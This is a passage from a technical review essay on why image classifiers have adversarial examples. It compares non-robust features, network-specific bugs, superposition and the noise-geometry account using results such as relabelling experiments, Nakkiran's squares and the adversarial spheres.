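The noise account does not predict that the new network would learn anything from the changes. If errors fill a half-space at a given distance from an image, the error rate under noise is the same whichever direction the half-space lies in, so the rate gives no information about the direction of the nearest error. The relabelling experiment shows that this direction is informative, because a change that makes one network classify an image as a cat also helps another network learn to recognise real cats.

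The distance to a network's boundary also doesn't explain transfer, in which an attack made for one network fools another. In 3,072 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost at right angles. If two networks had boundaries at the same distance but facing in random directions, a step that carried a picture straight across one boundary would typically move it towards or away from the other by only about 2% of the step's length. Attacks would hardly ever transfer, yet Szegedy and co-authors found that they often do. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that networks trained on the same kind of photographs learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses a feature in one network reverses it in others.

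They tested this by training five different architectures on the fixed-permutation pictures made with the ResNet-50. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often. The pattern was the same when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the intended wrong label. Five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture's close resemblance to the ResNet-50 could raise both figures. But the result connects transfer to something networks can learn from the data, a connection that error rates under noise do not show.

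Some attacks don't use features that different networks share. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and measured how much an attack on the original network changed the copies' combined response to a picture. If the change was small, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the original network. They counted a change as small if it was less than a tenth of the usual difference between pictures from the two classes. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64% of successful attacks caused only a small change at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

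So the smallest attacks often exploit quirks, and larger ones mostly use shared features. The noise account is about the nearest error, but the changes in the relabelling experiment could be up to 0.5 long, several times the distances at which PGD found errors in two of the CIFAR-10 slices that Gilmer and his co-authors published. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about moderately large attacks, but weaker evidence about the nearest errors.

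Ilyas and his co-authors argued that networks would still have adversarial examples as long as they relied on fragile patterns, even if researchers fixed other defects. They never claimed that non-robust features cause all adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran had made some that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns little, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to how networks store features.

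### Could the new network have learned something else?

*Distill* published several comments on the work, and two of them offered other explanations for the relabelling result. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh asked whether the changes might contain faint traces of robust features. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning new labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but if an attacker then moves the feature by 0.1 towards each target, it becomes slightly correlated with the new labels. A network could learn that correlation and use it to recognise ordinary cats.

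To measure the leakage, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be checked exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. Trained on the random-target pictures, the new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The leak is a larger share of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since a deeper robust network might find more leakage.

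With the fixed permutation, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed this version partly to deal with leakage. In the cat-and-dog example, swapping the labels gives the robust feature a correlation of −1, and an attack of 0.1 can only raise it to −0.9, so anything a network learns from that feature will lower its test accuracy. Goh accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in this version. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%.

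Goh had also found a weakness in the definitions. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as a useful, non-robust feature, even though neither part is both predictive and fragile. The fixed permutation helps with this problem too, because an attack would reverse only the useless part. The new network would then connect the robust part with the wrong class and do badly on ordinary photographs.

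Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was just copying the old one, which is known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it can't have been copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They said that if it was copying features, this was what they had hypothesized, because copied features help with real photographs only if they were useful in the first place. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, observes that even the sceptics in this exchange replicated and extended the findings.

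### What the later theory adds

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first mathematical explanation of why a network can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples. A very simple classifier shows the main idea. It has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and its weights w are the average of the training pictures xₙ, each multiplied by its label yₙ. The most effective change of length ε towards a target tₙ is εtₙw/‖w‖. Although this change looks like noise, it is a scaled sum of all the training pictures.

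If we train another classifier of the same kind on the altered pictures and their target labels, its weights are

w′ = (1/N) Σ tₙxₙ + εw/‖w‖,

where N is the number of pictures. The sum contains the visible pictures with their new labels. When the targets are random, these largely cancel as N grows. The other term doesn't shrink, because every change contributes in the same direction, so the new classifier ends up close to the old one.

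A complete swap of labels is harder to explain. The sum is then −w, so the new classifier recovers the old direction only if ε is greater than the length of w. Kumano and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their main theorem explains the random version, but for swapped labels they also had to assume that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features.

Their proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and training pictures that are nearly at right angles to one another. They also cover changes to only a few pixels, and changes added to pure noise instead of photographs. A network trained only on that altered noise could still classify natural images. Their follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops the condition on the training pictures but needs a sufficiently wide hidden layer. It proves that the old and new networks agree on pictures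 that are far enough from the boundary and meet certain other conditions. Neither result applies directly to a deep network like ResNet-50.

These proofs strengthen the claim that adversarial changes carry information about the classes. That information consists of ordinary training pictures added together, and Kumano and colleagues explicitly leave open whether it is robust. A network's ability to learn from adversarial changes is therefore not enough to show that it learned fragile patterns. The evidence for fragility comes from the fixed permutation and from the much poorer results when a robust network made the changes.

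Researchers also dispute how far these patterns are real properties of the world. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), Li, Wang and others argued in 2023 that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised learning, where networks train on labelled examples. The paper also identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to non-robust features. Evidently, a pattern can be useful on average but still mislead a network about a particular photograph. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical data too.

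### How near the errors are, and why

Gilmer and Hendrycks did not dispute the experiments. They saw non-robust features as one case of networks' general reliance on superficial statistics. They cited networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs that had been filtered to keep only the finest detail. The networks labelled half of the filtered pictures correctly, though the pictures look plain grey to people. Small adversarial changes can disrupt such statistics, and so can noise and fog. Gilmer and Hendrycks warned that adversarial training may only replace one set of superficial statistics with another, since in one test it reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

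Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a wider range of changes, and said that finding other useful patterns invisible to people would support their own thesis. The remaining disagreement was about noise, since they thought non-robust features could themselves cause fragility under noise. Ilyas and his co-authors had made a similar point about the noise paper. They said the paper offered a natural explanation of adversarial vulnerability if we take fragility under noise as given, but did not address where that fragility comes from.

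Both accounts can be right, because they may be answers to different questions. In the two-number example, the classifier has a flat boundary, so the half-space formula is exact. With noise of σ = 0.1, the classifier mislabels about 21% of the noisy copies of a typical picture, and the formula correctly converts this rate into a distance of 0.08. We can find how near the error is without knowing anything about features, but to explain why it is so near, we have to know that the classifier gives most of its weight to a faint number that the noise swamps. That also explains why the error lies in the direction of the faint number, and why another classifier trained on similar data would have an error in the same place.

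Ilyas and colleagues expected noise to affect non-robust features most, so they expected adding noise during training to discourage a network from relying on them. This happens in the example. When we train the classifier on noisy copies with σ = 0.1, the best weights become 3.8 for the strong number and 4.8 for the faint one. The distance to the boundary grows from 0.08 to 0.66 and errors under the same noise almost disappear, but the error rate on clean pictures rises from 0.07% to 1.7%. The classifier becomes less vulnerable to both adversarial changes and noise because both weaknesses come from relying on the faint number, so the middle reading holds in this example and the strong one does not.

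Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved a related result for networks. In their model, robust features are sparse and non-robust features are dense, and adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones. But they assumed that the data contain both kinds, as the two-number example does, so the proof can't show that photographs contain both.

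The pictures rebuilt from a robust network would allow a more direct test. If non-robust features cause errors both under attack and under random noise, a network trained on those pictures should make fewer of both. Ilyas and colleagues measured such a network's accuracy under attack but reported no error rates under Gaussian noise.

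## The case that the cause lies in the trained network

Non-robust features are patterns in the photographs, so any network trained on those photographs might learn them. Other researchers look for the cause in the network. Training may leave faults that another training run would not repeat, or a network may store what it has learned in a way an attacker can exploit. If so, a network could be vulnerable even without non-robust features in its data.

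### Attacks that fool only one network

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that work on one network and almost no others. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting points, then changed each picture in small steps that pushed the target towards a chosen wrong label and the other ten towards the correct one. Nakkiran then tried the altered pictures on a new ResNet-18 not used in the attack.

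| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Correct labels after retraining | Shifted labels after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns come from a repeat of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, in which every altered picture takes the label of the next class. A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned the shifted labels and hardly ever gave the correct ones.

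The altered pictures' failure to fool other networks is better evidence that the cause lies in the trained network than a new network's failure to learn from them. The attack also pushes ten other networks towards the correct class, so it may strengthen the real patterns of a cat in a picture now labelled "deer". A new network trained on such pictures would then learn to call cats "deer", whether or not the changes also contained patterns of real deer. But the target still mislabels pictures that networks with the same architecture and training data get right, so it must have a weakness of its own.

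Ordinary attacks at 8/255 don't usually exploit such weaknesses, since Crawford and colleagues traced hardly any of the successful ones to quirks of a single network. Nakkiran similarly wrote that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well".

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues repeated that they had never attributed every adversarial example to useful features, and they said the result supported their view. A new network learned almost nothing useful from the attack that did not transfer, which fits the trend they had found across five architectures.

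The noise account does not depend on whether the cause lies in the trained network. An error region found in only one network adds to that network's error rate under noise just as a shared region does, and the half-space formula is the same for both.

### Fitting wrong labels

Nakkiran also designed a task in which the data seem to contain nothing fragile to learn. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. One label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell white from black even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9.

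Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The wrong labels explain the difference. A white square labelled "black" differs from the other white squares only in its faint pixel noise. To fit that label, the network has to respond strongly to tiny differences, and an attacker can use the same sensitivity. The pixel noise is necessary too, because without it the network couldn't tell the mislabelled squares from the others.

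Engstrom and colleagues called the squares a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They added that the networks stay robust without label noise or overfitting, so the dataset still matters. Nakkiran also objected to their definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, there is a fragile function that gives the same values on all real pictures and differs only on inputs close to them. By that definition, every dataset has non-robust features, and whether they matter depends on which functions a network tends to learn.

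The squares are also compatible with the noise account, although this is an inference. Every test picture is a plain square plus random noise, so a mistake on a new square is an error under noise. Nakkiran does not give the rate of such mistakes. If it were 1%, a version of the isoperimetric bound for this kind of noise would put at least half of the squares within an ℓ2 distance of 0.19 of an error, compared with a length of about 3.2 for the pixel noise. The network would then make errors in noise because it overfits, and geometry would explain why those errors are so close to the squares.

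This example proves that fitting wrong labels can be enough to make a network fragile. Nakkiran did not measure how much of the fragility of photograph classifiers comes from wrong labels.

### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is a different kind of explanation because it can make a network vulnerable even when training has gone well. Each layer of a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think each property the network detects, such as fur or a wheel, has its own direction in this space. They call these properties features. Ilyas and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any function of the picture.

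A space with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more than m features in it, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one picture and so rarely interfere with one another.

Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ the strength of that feature in the picture. The activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read off feature j, the network measures how far h extends along vⱼ, which gives

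vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over every feature except j. The first term is the strength of feature j, and the sum is interference from the others. Each feature interferes in proportion to its own strength and to its overlap with feature j.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition lets an attacker change the readout of one feature by slightly altering many unrelated ones. Without superposition, the readout of the first feature weights the features (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so the other features also affect the readout. In their small models, attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's length did more than three times as much damage once superposition had formed. Vulnerability also closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

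Unlike the overfitting in Nakkiran's squares, superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data, so more data would not necessarily help. But Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### What interference does to random noise

The readout formula also has a consequence for random noise, which the following calculation derives from the formula, not from measurements on a real network.

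Suppose that a network packs 100 features evenly into 20 dimensions. Each pair of directions then overlaps by about 0.2, some positively and some negatively. Suppose that the network makes a mistake if the readout of one feature rises by 0.5. Without overlaps, an attacker would have to raise that feature by the full 0.5. With overlaps, the attacker can raise it by just 0.1 and move each of the other 99 by 0.02, up or down according to the sign of its overlap. The interference adds about 0.4 (99 × 0.02 × 0.2) to the readout, which brings the total rise to about 0.5. The whole change has an ℓ2 length of 0.22, compared with 0.5 without overlaps.

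Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, added to all 100 features, moves the other features much further than the attacker did, but in unrelated directions, so most of the interference cancels. The remaining interference typically shifts the readout by about 0.2, compared with about 2 if 99 movements of 0.1 all pushed the readout the same way. When the noise in the feature itself is included, the readout rises by more than 0.5 in about 1.2% of noisy copies, compared with about three in ten million if the features didn't overlap.

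The half-space formula is exact in both cases because the readout is a weighted sum, which makes its boundary flat. An error rate of 1.2% gives a distance of 0.22, and a rate of three in ten million gives 0.5. Superposition increases the errors under noise and brings the nearest error closer, but it doesn't change the relation between the two. In this simple case, superposition is compatible with the half-space model and could explain why the boundary is so close to the image.

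Superposition causes both kinds of error here, so the middle reading of the noise claim would hold but the strong one would not, as in the two-number example. The calculation also suggests why a network might do well on clean photographs but badly on noisy ones. A photograph contains few of the features, while noise weakly activates nearly all of them.

Real networks are harder to predict because they have many layers, with thresholds between them that suppress weak interference. Those thresholds might remove most of the interference from random noise but let through the interference that an attacker has lined up. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can also exploit overlaps at every layer. Either effect could curve the boundary towards the image and bring errors closer than the half-space formula predicts. Similarly,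 the mathematical theory of storing many features in few dimensions guarantees accurate recovery under random conditions but not against an adversary.

### From small models to image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and try to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer caused the models to store more of them. The models generally became more vulnerable as superposition increased, although vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features in ordinary models was about twice that in robust ones.

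Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so they tested only whether making such a network more robust reduces it. They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different attack limits, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each one's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate.

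That evidence is indirect as well as one-way. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that other causes of better reconstruction remain untested. For example, adversarial training might make a network discard detail, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and got a different result. It estimated how many features a network effectively uses from how evenly the network's activity is spread over the features of a sparse autoencoder. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this number. Adversarial training doubled the number on some two-class tasks but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early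 layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

These results count against the simple rule that fewer features make a network safer. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference matters, because a network could store more features but arrange them so that their overlaps do less harm. Bereska and colleagues describe their number as a proxy, and it depends on how well the autoencoder has found the features.

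In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer of a classifier, where the direction for each class can be read from the weights. They began with an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. After any change to the input, they could recalculate the correct answer and check that the network had made a mistake.

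Their network was linear and had fewer internal dimensions than classes. They proved that the most effective change from class j to class k is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W maps the input to the internal dimensions and wⱼ and wₖ are the two class directions. The changes that PGD found pointed in almost the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

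As Shi and colleagues observe, this agreement alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The same formula gives the best attack on any linear network, whether or not its features overlap. The comparisons between networks are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned class directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four.

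The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. On this account the data still matter, because correlations in the data influence which features overlap.

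For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, they used the overlaps in this layer to predict how an attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. One attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

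Their test of ordinary image corruptions, such as noise, blur and bad weather, is the closest they came to the question of random noise:

| Dimensions per class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on corrupted images follows clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stays low throughout. They conclude that reduced network capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability. But the table also includes a result that is hard to explain by superposition, because widening the layer greatly reduced the overlaps between classes, yet the networks remained almost as easy to attack. The overlaps in the last layer helped predict how an attack would affect the other classes,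 but they were evidently not the main reason attacks succeeded. Superposition in earlier layers, which this experiment did not control, might still contribute.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The evidence from small models supports their claim. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is still unresolved whether this mechanism is necessary in deep networks in general, and how common it is in them.

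### Networks that have learned nothing

A network can be sensitive to tiny changes before any training. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the weights of a random linear classifier with two possible answers point almost at right angles to any given picture. The weighted sum of the picture's pixel values is therefore close to zero, and the picture lies close to the boundary. The typical distance is the picture's length divided by √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that is about 1.8% of its length.

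In 2020, Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham extended this result to networks with many layers. They proved that random networks have adversarial examples about this close if each layer is narrower than the one before, and others later removed the condition on width. Those proofs covered only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position in the picture.

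*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers two kinds of convolutional network. One needs only its first layer to be convolutional and random, but every activation function must be odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. The other uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It can have any fixed number of random layers, but the number of values at each position must grow faster than the logarithm of the input's size. A colour photograph has only three values per position, so the theorem fits real image classifiers loosely at best.

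The guarantee also allows large changes to the picture. For a fully connected network with odd activations and 3,072 inputs, it reaches 95% confidence only if the change can be about a fifth as long as the picture, with both measured as vectors. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the distance shrinks as the dimension grows.

Daniely's proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, which is related to the theorem about Gaussian noise. A random network treats all rotations of an input alike on average. If it gives each of its two answers on a reasonable share of the rotated inputs, almost every rotated input must be close to the boundary between the answers, so the original input probably is too.

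In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the distance to the order of the picture's length divided by the square root of the total number of inputs, which is essentially the smallest possible. They also proved that a single gradient step finds such a change with probability at least 95%. Their result requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

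These networks have learned no features, fitted no wrong labels and stored nothing useful in superposition, so none of those things can be necessary for a tiny change to reverse a network's answer. The proofs require only that both answers be common enough and do not use a test error rate, so mistakes on test data cannot explain all such sensitivity.

The noise account works better because the geometry is so similar. If we add a noise vector a tenth as long as the picture's vector, the random linear classifier changes its answer on about 3% of noisy copies, averaged over possible weights. Its boundary is flat, so the half-space formula correctly relates this rate to the picture's distance from the boundary. Here, both the rate and the distance come from random weights in a high-dimensional space.

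However, an untrained network's answers are no better than guesses, and the theorems show only that those answers change, not that they become wrong. Training could move pictures away from the boundary, and the proofs do not establish how far. Daniely cites work by other researchers showing that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples, but the theorems for deeper networks apply only before training. They also do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since the boundaries of two networks with independent random weights would face unrelated directions.

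## Whether the bound explains vulnerability or only sets a minimum

The isoperimetric theorem holds for error sets of any shape, so it can establish only what is true of all of them. Gilmer and colleagues use it to show that, for a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the distance from a typical noisy image to the nearest error is at most 0.23. This sets only a minimum on how easy the network is to fool on noisy images, because the nearest error could be much closer.

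Suppose the errors form thin parallel layers throughout the space, each 0.0001 thick and spaced 0.01 apart. About 1% of noisy copies land in a layer, as with the half-space. But every copy is within 0.005 of an error, and half are within 0.0025, about a ninetieth of the distance the theorem allows. This arrangement is close to the scattered errors that Szegedy and his co-authors imagined, and the theorem does not rule it out.

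In the five networks that Gilmer and colleagues tested, noisy images were almost as far from errors as the theorem permits. The theorem explains why those errors are no farther away, but not why they are no nearer, which must be explained by something else about trained networks.

### Two error sets that separate noisy images from the clean one

The theorem also applies only to the noisy copies. The clean image is at the centre of the noise, but in 3,072 dimensions almost no copy lands near the centre, so we can't infer anything about the clean image from where most copies are. Two invented error sets, both with n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, illustrate this.

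In one example, the classifier is right about every point within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong about every point farther away. The length of the noise averages 5.54 with a standard deviation of only 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy has to move outwards by 0.16 to become an error, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.23. The clean image has to move 5.71, about 25 times the distance of 0.23 that the half-space formula predicts from the same 1% error rate.

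In the other case, the only errors form a ball of radius 0.05 centred 0.1 from the clean image, so the nearest error is 0.05 away. A noisy copy can land in the ball only if it is within 0.15 of the clean image, but nearly all copies are more than 5.3 away. The chance of landing there is at most the ball's volume multiplied by the highest density of the noise, which is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. For an error rate that low, the half-space formula puts the nearest error more than 15 away, at least 300 times the true distance.

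We can also add the small ball to a half-space of errors 0.23 from the image. The error rate stays at 1%, and the typical noisy copy stays exactly as far from an error as the theorem allows, but the clean image now has an error at 0.05. Attacks starting from noisy copies would give the same median distance with or without the ball. So the theorem alone doesn't show that the close fit Gilmer and colleagues found on noisy images also holds for clean ones.

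One real network is closer to the first of these cases. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues labels only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. If a typical digit had an error rate of 21.8%, a flat boundary would be about 0.23 away. But in a separate 2018 study led by Gilmer, the average distance to the nearest error found was 5.0 for this network and 1.3 for an ordinary one. Attacks can miss the nearest error, and Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller, but it would have to be twenty times smaller to match the formula.

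### Flatness as a premise

We can infer the clean image's distance to the boundary from an error rate only if we know something about the boundary's shape. Both invented error sets fail the curvature condition of Fawzi and colleagues. In each, the boundary is a sphere whose radius equals its distance from the clean image (5.71 in one case, 0.05 in the other), but for a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the condition requires a radius more than 15,000 times that distance.

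Franceschi and colleagues use a weaker premise, that the boundary is locally approximately flat. They define this with two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d from the image, where d is the distance to the nearest boundary point. Within some radius η of the image, every point on the near side of both planes must have the image's label, and every point beyond both must have a different one. They note that this only needs to hold with high probability. For the result to cover Gaussian noise, η must reach as far as the noise does. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, the boundary must therefore stay roughly flat out to a distance of about 5.5 for the result to predict an error at distance 0.23.

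Whether real boundaries meet this premise depends on the directions examined. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices of one network's boundary near a single image, which vary from flat to highly curved with the choice of directions. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is very far from the image. Noise moves the image in random directions and an attacker does not, so a boundary could appear flat under noise and still bulge towards the image in some other direction.

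The argument also risks being circular. The most direct evidence that boundaries are flat enough is that distances found by PGD match the half-space formula, but flatness was supposed to explain those distances. The noise account avoids this circularity because there is other evidence for flatness, such as the measurements Fawzi and his co-authors made in random subspaces. The step to clean images is still empirical, though, and researchers have to check it again for each new kind of network.

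### How much work "nonzero" can do

Gilmer and colleagues write that noisy images have errors close by "only because test error is nonzero", and they use the theorem to make this precise. Their claim is true when taken literally, but it conveys almost no information.

Gaussian noise has some chance, however slight, of reaching any part of the space, so any error region with a little thickness in every direction has a positive probability. A network's error regions normally have such thickness because its scores change continuously, so a wrong label whose score is clearly highest at one point also has the highest score at points very close by. In practice, then, a nonzero error rate means only that an error region exists somewhere in the space. That region might be at a distance of 50 from the image, too far away to be useful to an attacker, so a nonzero error rate alone explains little about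 why there are errors near the image.

They make the better claim in their next sentence, which is about "the error rates we actually observe". Only the size of the error rate can explain the vulnerability, and the observed rates are large enough to do so. Gilmer and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on noise of σ = 0.1, and about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. For each of those images, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.31 of an error.

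The theorem's limit on the distance to the nearest error rises very slowly as the error rate under noise falls. At a rate of 10⁻²⁰, the limit is only 0.93, about a sixth of the length of the noise. This supports the noise account in one way, because even errors far too rare for anyone to observe would have to be close. But it also means that their closeness depends mostly on the geometry of high-dimensional noise and comparatively little on how often a particular network fails.

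Rates that low also arise in practice. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) studied a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had shown that it could violate 172 of 500 specified properties. They drew 10 billion random inputs for each property and found no violation for eight of the 172.

Webb and colleagues' own method did find violations for all 172. It scores random inputs by how close the network comes to an error on each, keeps the tenth that come closest, moves those around at random to make new inputs, and repeats. It can therefore estimate an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ as the product of twenty probabilities of about one in ten. Even so, one experiment treated any rate below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero, so the small ball described above would pass as perfectly safe. Webb and colleagues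 acknowledge that someone who faces a deliberate attacker may care more about the distance to the nearest error than about how common errors are. They drew inputs uniformly rather than from a Gaussian, but the same distinction between distance and frequency applies.

### Two concentric spheres

An artificial task with no uncertainty in its data can show how much an error rate determines about a classifier's vulnerability. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two spheres with the same centre. Each data point is a list of n numbers, usually 500, at a distance of exactly 1 or exactly 1.3 from the origin, and the label records which. A perfect classifier exists, and the right answer is unambiguous for every point on either sphere.

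The error rate here is the share of a sphere that a network mislabels, with no noise added. Noisy copies of an image also lie close to a sphere, so the mathematics is nearly the same. But this task has no data point at the centre, so the difficulty about the clean image does not arise.

The theorem in the study covers any model that labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, where p is at least one half. The average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most of the order of

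Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

The proof starts from an older result that, among error sets covering the same share of a sphere, a round cap has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where n is large, each coordinate of a random point follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers a share μ of the sphere therefore begins only about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, and almost all points are close to the equator. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, that height is 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues used this expression as their optimal curve and checked it by sampling a million points and measuring each point's distance to caps.

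They then trained 60 networks, using three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starting points for each combination. The architectures ranged from a simple network that squares its hidden values to one with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. The attack was a form of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so each error it finds is a legitimate data point with a known label. At various stages of training, the average distance to an error was always close to the optimal curve. The comparison stops where networks become too accurate for their error rate to be estimated from a million random points.

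One network beyond that range had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. With the attack, they still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

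For an error rate of 10⁻⁷, the optimal curve allows an average distance to the nearest error of up to about 0.23. This network's average of 0.18 is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't predict it. If the errors formed a cap with an average distance of 0.18, they would cover about three points in 100,000, and the test on the inner sphere should have turned up roughly 300 errors. The network's real error rate is unknown. If it were 10⁻²⁰, the curve would allow an average distance of 0.41, more than twice what the attack found. The nearest errors may also be closer than the attack found, because it stopped at the first error it met. This network is more vulnerable than its error rate requires, but nobody can calculate by what factor without knowing the rate.

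The slices through the space also differ from those of a half-space. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary runs between the spheres. In a slice along two directions chosen by the attack, the network mislabels the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere, although it mislabels fewer than one in 10 million points overall.

### Why the spheres produce errors at all

Gilmer and colleagues wrote that their theorem "reduces the question" of adversarial examples to the question of why there is a small amount of classification error. In this task they could also work on the second question, using the network that squares its hidden values. After a rotation of the input, its boundary is an ellipsoid,

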